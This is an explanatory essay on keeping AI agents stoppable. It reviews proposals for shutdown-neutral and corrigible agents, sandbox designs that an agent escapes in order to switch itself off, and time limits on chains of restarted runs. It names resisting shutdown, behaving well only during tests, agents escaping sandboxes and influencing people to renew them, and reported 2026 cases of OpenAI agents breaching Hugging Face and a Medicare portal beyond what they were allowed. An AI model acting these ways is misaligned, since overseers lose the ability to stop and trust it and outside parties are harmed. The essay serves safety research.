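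In the first two rows, an ordinary agent resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. The POST-agent allows shutdown because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip at either length. The agent's goal can be almost anything, which is a major attraction of the proposal. The agent can still invest, and would give up a dollar in the first step to get three in the second, because 0 + 3 is more than 1 + 1.

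The key condition is that for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good for every length of time the agent might run, and better for at least one. Thornley argues that this is nearly always true, because resisting uses time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goal. One exception is an agent that blocks its shutdown button by building a factory on top of it because the site is convenient, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down.

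The last row of the table is another exception. The agent takes a successful escape as evidence that it can make 10 paperclips in the second step, so the sum favours resisting. Thornley replies that escaping with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In the numerical example, that attempt raises its chance of surviving the first step from 10 to 10.01 per cent. This argument is plausible for typical cases, but a proof covering every case would need more.

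Sub-agents may also resist shutdown. Thornley expects an agent that copies itself to produce equally neutral copies, and considers non-neutral ones harder to make. But an agent that starts a different, ready-made model doesn't face that difficulty.

Training for POST uses a reward that falls when the agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. It also prevents the agent from remembering its earlier choices, so the agent's best strategy is to choose the length at random. The method has worked in *gridworlds*, simple simulated mazes in which an agent collects coins.

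POST is easier to test than uncertainty about human wishes, because Thornley defines it by what the agent chooses. An engineer can offer the agent pairs of runs and count its choices. But POST covers every pair of runs, including some that no test will contain. An agent that chooses randomly in a maze may not do so when it controls a database.

Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an example in which pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, leaving time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent always presses it, while the neutral agent presses it only sometimes, even if the extra steps would yield a thousand coins. Likewise, if training treats a flat battery as a shutdown, a neutral robot won't interrupt its work to recharge. In reply to a related objection, Thornley says the agent makes no mistake by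 its own preferences, since it has none between short and long runs. But the user does prefer the longer run, and gets fewer coins when the agent doesn't press the button.

### Ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps the agent's ordinary goal but ranks four others above it. In order of priority, the agent should defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off future options, and do its task. Each goal has its own score, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores.

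The weights must be far enough apart that lower goals can't outweigh deference. In Nayebi's version of the off-switch game, waiting for the human scores +1 and bypassing the human scores −1, so with a weight of 100 the agent loses 200 points by bypassing. Suppose truthfulness has a weight of 60, low impact 50 and the task 1, with task scores between −10 and 10. The agent could gain at most 120 + 50 + 20 = 190 points on these three by bypassing the human, so it waits. The task score must have a limit, because otherwise a large enough score could outweigh any fixed penalty.

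Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, every optimal policy for a single decision waits for the human, leaves the off switch working and sends only true messages. This holds no matter how uncertain the agent is about what the human wants, and even if the human makes mistakes. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. A migration agent that waited for human approval at every call might need 400 approvals.

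*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also ranks shutdown above the task. According to *The Law of Stop*, this solution requires an infinite gap between the two and works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the move to a safe state.

Of the four answers, Nayebi's covers imperfect training in the most detail. The probability that a single decision breaks a safety rule is at most C × ε. The term ε is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned score, and C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins in the weights. If each margin is 30 points, C is 0.1, and ε must be below 0.01 for the bound to guarantee a failure rate below one in 1,000.

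To verify this, an engineer would need to know the largest error over every possible history, which a test set can't establish. If the network badly misjudges deference in one strange situation, the bound may be useless. The version for longer tasks uses the average squared error, which tests can estimate for situations like those tested. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is whether the training data cover enough cases and whether the network generalises from them. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, although an algorithm can decide whether it will do so within a limited number of steps.

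### An agent whose goal is to shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) makes shutdown the agent's main goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which the agent gets a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. That agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful.

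Conitzer makes the agent useful by putting its shutdown button out of reach. The agent works in a weak sandbox (a restricted environment) inside a much stronger one, and the button is between the two. Its primary goal is to press the button, and its secondary goal is to help its users, so it does useful work as long as it can't reach the button. If it is capable enough to be dangerous, it breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off. For example, if unrestricted web access would be dangerous, the designers can set up a public web page that shuts the agent down when the agent visits it.

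The theorem states that nobody ever creates an AI with dangerous capabilities, under four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

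The one-step proof is that any dangerous system would have had a weaker predecessor that shut itself down, after which the developers would have stopped. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and offers the theorem mainly to show what could go wrong. Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. The agent might also delay its shutdown while it prepares, create other systems to make sure it stays off, or choose a destructive way to stop.

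This design does not guarantee how quickly the agent halts after someone presses the button. The agent has no incentive to disable the button, but it may have an incentive to get people to press it, which would violate the second condition of Thornley's version.

A developer can partly test the third assumption by putting a system in the sandbox and seeing whether it leaves and presses the button. If it stays, it may be unable to escape or may have some other goal. Conitzer notes that a model instructed earlier to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it has finished the secondary one. Training can also produce a system that pursues the right goal only in situations that resemble its evaluations.

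### The sceptical case

Thorstad argues that none of this shows that an AI system about to cause an existential catastrophe would be difficult to shut down. The general argument shows that staying on helps with many individual goals. But an agent may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and whether it resists depends on how it weighs them. A catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals that staying on is supposed to serve. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow goes further and, according to Clark, concludes that an agent with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to act for its own survival.

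Thorstad replies to Thornley's First Theorem with the example of a dog that has something disgusting in its mouth. The dog prefers to eat it but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about human wishes may prefer to comply for that reason alone. Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care about tampering as such would then not hold.

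This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems alone establish a catastrophic risk, but it is less useful to a company that wants a guarantee. An operator may ask the agent to stop the migration because another job needs the server, without warning of any disaster. The agent may then reasonably believe that finishing would serve the company better. Some AI models have failed to comply with shutdown in tests, although Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to support broad conclusions.

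### Theorems about ideal agents and trained networks

Training rewards an agent in some situations but does not determine what it will do in others. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) studies an agent that has learned one of the many goals consistent with its training and then enters a new situation. The agent can shut down or go to states it never visited in training, including one it can keep returning to.

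If shutdown is best under some goal in the new situation, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of the state the agent can revisit creates a new goal. This goal fits the training equally well, because neither reward played a part in training. If the agent cares enough about the future, shutdown is no longer best under the new goal, because the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly. So for every goal that favours shutdown there is at least one that doesn't, and each further state of this kind adds more goals that don't.

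The conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown also depends on the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any of these goals. Thorstad rejects this assumption because neural networks, like people, apply what they learn to new cases. Someone who has learned not to steal goats doesn't need separate training not to steal albino snakes, and a network that has complied with many stop requests will probably comply with a slightly different one.

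Thorstad's objection gives a reason to think compliance is more likely, but it doesn't show how likely a given network is to comply. Methods for proving facts about neural controllers have handled systems with two variables, while a language-model agent can receive any text as input. Behavioural tests are possible, but an agent that recognises a test might comply only during the test.

A statement such as "this agent is neutral about when it stops" can therefore be an assumption in a proof, supported by test results. An engineer can enforce the 30-second limit on tool calls, but nobody can yet enforce what goals an agent has.

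## Harm before the stop and runs that start again

An agent that always halts within a minute of a stop signal, and has no reason to resist it, can still do most of its damage before anyone sends the signal. A scheduler can also start the agent again after it halts.

### Exposure

The *exposure* of a system is the time from its first harmful action until it has halted. When a person stops the system,

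exposure = time to notice + time to decide + stop latency

Suppose the migration agent starts writing customers' addresses into the wrong records at noon, one batch every 30 seconds. A customer complains at 12:25. The operator investigates whether the agent is responsible and presses stop at 12:35, and everything has halted by 12:36. The agent damages 50 batches before anyone notices, 20 while the operator investigates and two during the stop.

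A proof that the system meets the stop requirement bounds only the stop latency, which accounts for two of the 72 batches. Cutting that latency from 60 seconds to one would save at most two batches. A check that detected the wrong addresses after five minutes would save 40.

The designer can limit the time to decide by having the system stop automatically if nobody answers an alarm within, say, two minutes, although unanswered false alarms would then stop it too. The time to notice is harder to limit. The requirement "Every harmful action raises an alarm within 60 seconds" has the same form as the stop requirement, but an engineer can prove that a system meets it only for harm that software can recognise. A monitor can easily detect that an agent has overspent its budget, but it can detect a wrong address only if it has the correct one to compare.

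A fixed deadline limits exposure, the time during which an agent can do harm, even if nobody notices a problem. An agent that must halt by six can't damage records after six. But some harm takes almost no time. If the agent deletes the old database in a single call, stopping it a minute later doesn't bring the records back.

### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents show how long noticing can take. Both involved agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running internally.

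According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the company's own systems on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and began to contain them.

By then Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* adds that containment took two days from detection. The people who could have stopped the agents at their source didn't yet know there was a reason to.

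The other incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to public and non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, though the government believes the agent saw no personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June and says OpenAI learned of it in August.

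Documents tabled in the Australian parliament place the access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access began | 11 July | 18 June |
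| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | between 1 and 12 August |
| Time between | 9 days | 44 to 55 days |
| The same time in minutes | about 13,000 | about 63,000 to 79,000 |
| A typical bound on stop latency | 1 minute | 1 minute |

A perfect stop button would have barely changed these figures. In the Medicare case, a stop signal in August could not have changed what the agent had already read in June.

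Deciding whether to stop a run can also take days. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to agents in an earlier run of the same cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. The activity continued until a second alert on 5 July, when responders took the affected service offline. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. A rule that automatically stopped a run at every alert would have stopped this one on 27 June, but it would also have stopped every harmless run that triggered the same alert.

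The stop took longer than a minute too. OpenAI stopped the active tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July, but it reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down only by 23 July. It then found another, low-traffic version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI may have spent some of this time deciding how much to shut down, but nobody can prove that a copy missing from the list will stop within a minute.

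After an incident is noticed, more time passes before the people affected find out. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency that runs Medicare's systems on 10 September, 83 days after the access, and the agency's security staff found the email about 36 hours later. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

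Better monitoring can shorten these delays. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models during tests. It then reported another breach to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. That is much shorter than 83 days, but it is only one case, and 48 hours is still a long delay.

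### A clock limit on a faster system

A time limit caps how long an agent works, but the amount it can do in that time grows with its speed and the number of copies working at once. A one-hour limit that was cautious for one slow agent may be generous for 60 fast ones.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines and the agents worked on it for 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

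If that estimate is right, the agents were about 33 times as fast. An 11-day limit would have stopped the engineers after about 3 per cent of the job, but the agents finished all of it in that time. The factor is rough because no team attempted the job for comparison. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

Much of the speed came from parallel work. Sumner divided the translation among four groups of 16 copies of the model, which together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak, or roughly 20 per copy. The first translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the code worked yet, and the agents then had to make it compile and pass Bun's tests.

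Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting their instructions. Even so, about two minutes into the first attempt at the whole translation, the agents were interfering with each other's unfinished work. In the busiest hour they saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds, too fast for a person to check each one before the next arrived.

A faster agent can therefore do more damage during the same exposure. If the migration agent became 33 times as fast, it could damage 33 times as many records in 36 minutes, provided the database had that many. To keep the damage at the original 72 batches, the total exposure would have to fall to about 65 seconds. A stop latency of 60 seconds would leave about five seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do.

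A shutdown timer has the same weakness. It can remove an agent's reason to plan more than ten minutes ahead, but a system 144 times as fast can do a day's work in ten minutes.

A limit on work is less sensitive to speed than a time limit. Suppose 64 sub-agents share the migration and each makes a call every 30 seconds. A one-hour limit allows them 7,680 calls, while a shared budget of 400 calls runs out in just over three minutes. The budget has to be shared, since 400 calls for each sub-agent would allow 25,600 in total.

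Calls are still an imperfect measure, because one call may read a single record and another may start a script that changes a million. For the migration, the database could also limit the total number of records the agents may change. Neither limit helps much against an action that does all its harm at once, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. The company has to prevent that action by withholding access or requiring approval.

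### A chain of one-hour runs

Suppose the company gives the migration agent a limit of one hour, and a scheduler starts it again every hour. Before each run ends, the agent saves notes on what it has done and what it plans to do next. The next run begins by reading them. With times in seconds, the trace looks like this:

- 0: the first run starts.
- 3,500: it saves its notes and halts.
- 3,600: the second run starts and reads the notes.
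- 7,100: it saves its notes and halts.
- 7,200: the third run starts, and so on forever.

The requirement for a single run is

□(start → ◇[0,3600] halted)

The formula holds throughout this trace if *halted* means that the agent's program has exited, because every run exits after 3,500 seconds. Yet a scheduler starts new runs, so the agent works more than 97 per cent of the time and can pursue one plan for years. The formula fails under the broader definition, which also covers scheduled jobs, but an engineer who examines only the agent's program won't see the scheduler.

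A requirement for the whole chain needs its own formula. Let *inactive* mean that no run in the chain is in progress. A 24-hour limit, measured from the start of the first run, is then

◇[0,86400] □ inactive

All runs in the chain must stop within 24 hours, and none may start or resume after that. An enforcement mechanism can guarantee this limit by refusing to start runs that might last too long and by cutting off any run still active at the deadline.

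The proof for one run can use the seconds left as a ranking function, but every restart resets that number to 3,600. For the whole chain of runs, the engineer needs the pair (restarts left, seconds left) in lexicographic order. With 23 restarts, there are at most 24 runs and 24 hours of work. If the scheduler may wait up to ten minutes between runs, the chain can last 27 hours and 50 minutes, so meeting the 24-hour limit would require fewer restarts or shorter waits. The restart count must be stored where the agent can't write, so not in its notes.

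A company that needs the agent for longer can put the whole chain of runs on a 24-hour lease that a person renews, but this limits the total length only if the person eventually refuses to renew it.

The engineer also has to say which runs belong to the same chain. Deleting the notes doesn't necessarily separate them, because the next run can see in the new database which batches have moved. Runs with different tasks can also build on each other's work. OpenAI warns in its incident report that systems of agents can persist across tasks and share what they discover. Counting runs that share notes, passwords or an unfinished job is more practical than counting every run that can read something an earlier run wrote, which would put nearly every agent in a company in one chain. The engineer then has to accept that some information will pass between chains.

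### Time limits in layers

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, the forerunner of Safeguarded AI, includes renewal by design. Its top-level agents would run for a matter of days, after which human operators would decide whether to deploy them again. A top-level agent would hand most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter time limits, and would decide on its own whether to renew them.

Suppose a top-level agent may run for three days and each narrower agent for one hour. The top-level agent can then renew a narrower one about 70 times without asking anybody. Even if it starts the last one just before its own limit, all the agents stop within 73 hours, as long as the narrower agents can't start or renew others. The human decision about the top-level agent therefore bounds both layers, even though people never see most of the renewals.

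Dalrymple attached a condition to such pauses, which is that training must not reward the agent's actions before a pause for what it earns afterward. If the migration agent's score for one hour included the batches moved in the next, training could teach it to write notes that make renewal look like a good idea. Each run would still end on time, but the agent would have a reason to influence the person who decides whether to allow another.

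People may also approve renewals out of habit, or without understanding what they approve. At the Bun project's average rate, agents would save nearly 1,800 sets of changes in three days, so the operators would have to rely on summaries. In the review process in davidad's draft, the people affected receive a report on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it. A method such as a weighted vote then determines whether the policy is deployed. Such a review could inform renewals too, as long as the agent seeking renewal doesn't control the report.

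The length of the top-level limit is difficult to choose because a longer limit requires fewer decisions but gives people fewer chances to stop. With a three-day limit, 30 years would take about 3,650 approvals. The draft's limit of some decades is meant to balance the dangers of lock-in against the time people may need to solve alignment more fully.

Since davidad now calls the draft largely outdated, the layers are best read as an early design idea. Nobody has shown that people can make the top layer's decision well.

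### The machine that switches itself off

Critics object that guaranteed termination doesn't solve AI safety, because a useless machine can have it. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought of a box with a single switch. When somebody turns the switch on, a hand comes out and turns it off. This machine meets a deadline, obeys a stop signal and never restarts itself.

A specification therefore also has to define what the system must achieve. One commenter on davidad's draft illustrated this with a policy that puts two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and then shuts down. The proof must show that the policy very probably does this and has no other large effect on the world. The box fails the first condition, and an agent that takes over a laboratory to make the strawberries fails the second.

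The objection is stronger for jobs that never end. Critics argue that a safe AI system would at least have to protect people permanently from malicious AI systems, and it isn't clear how to turn that into a short task. A system could run briefly, write a plan for such a defence and halt, leaving people to approve the plan. But people can approve a bad plan, and a plan's effects may last for decades after the system halts.

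The reply is that termination can still help with the smaller goal of building an AI that does one task and then waits for another. The migration suits this approach because it has an end and the company can compare the two databases before relying on the result. Guarding the new database against intruders is ongoing, so the company must either renew the agent repeatedly or leave the database unguarded between runs.
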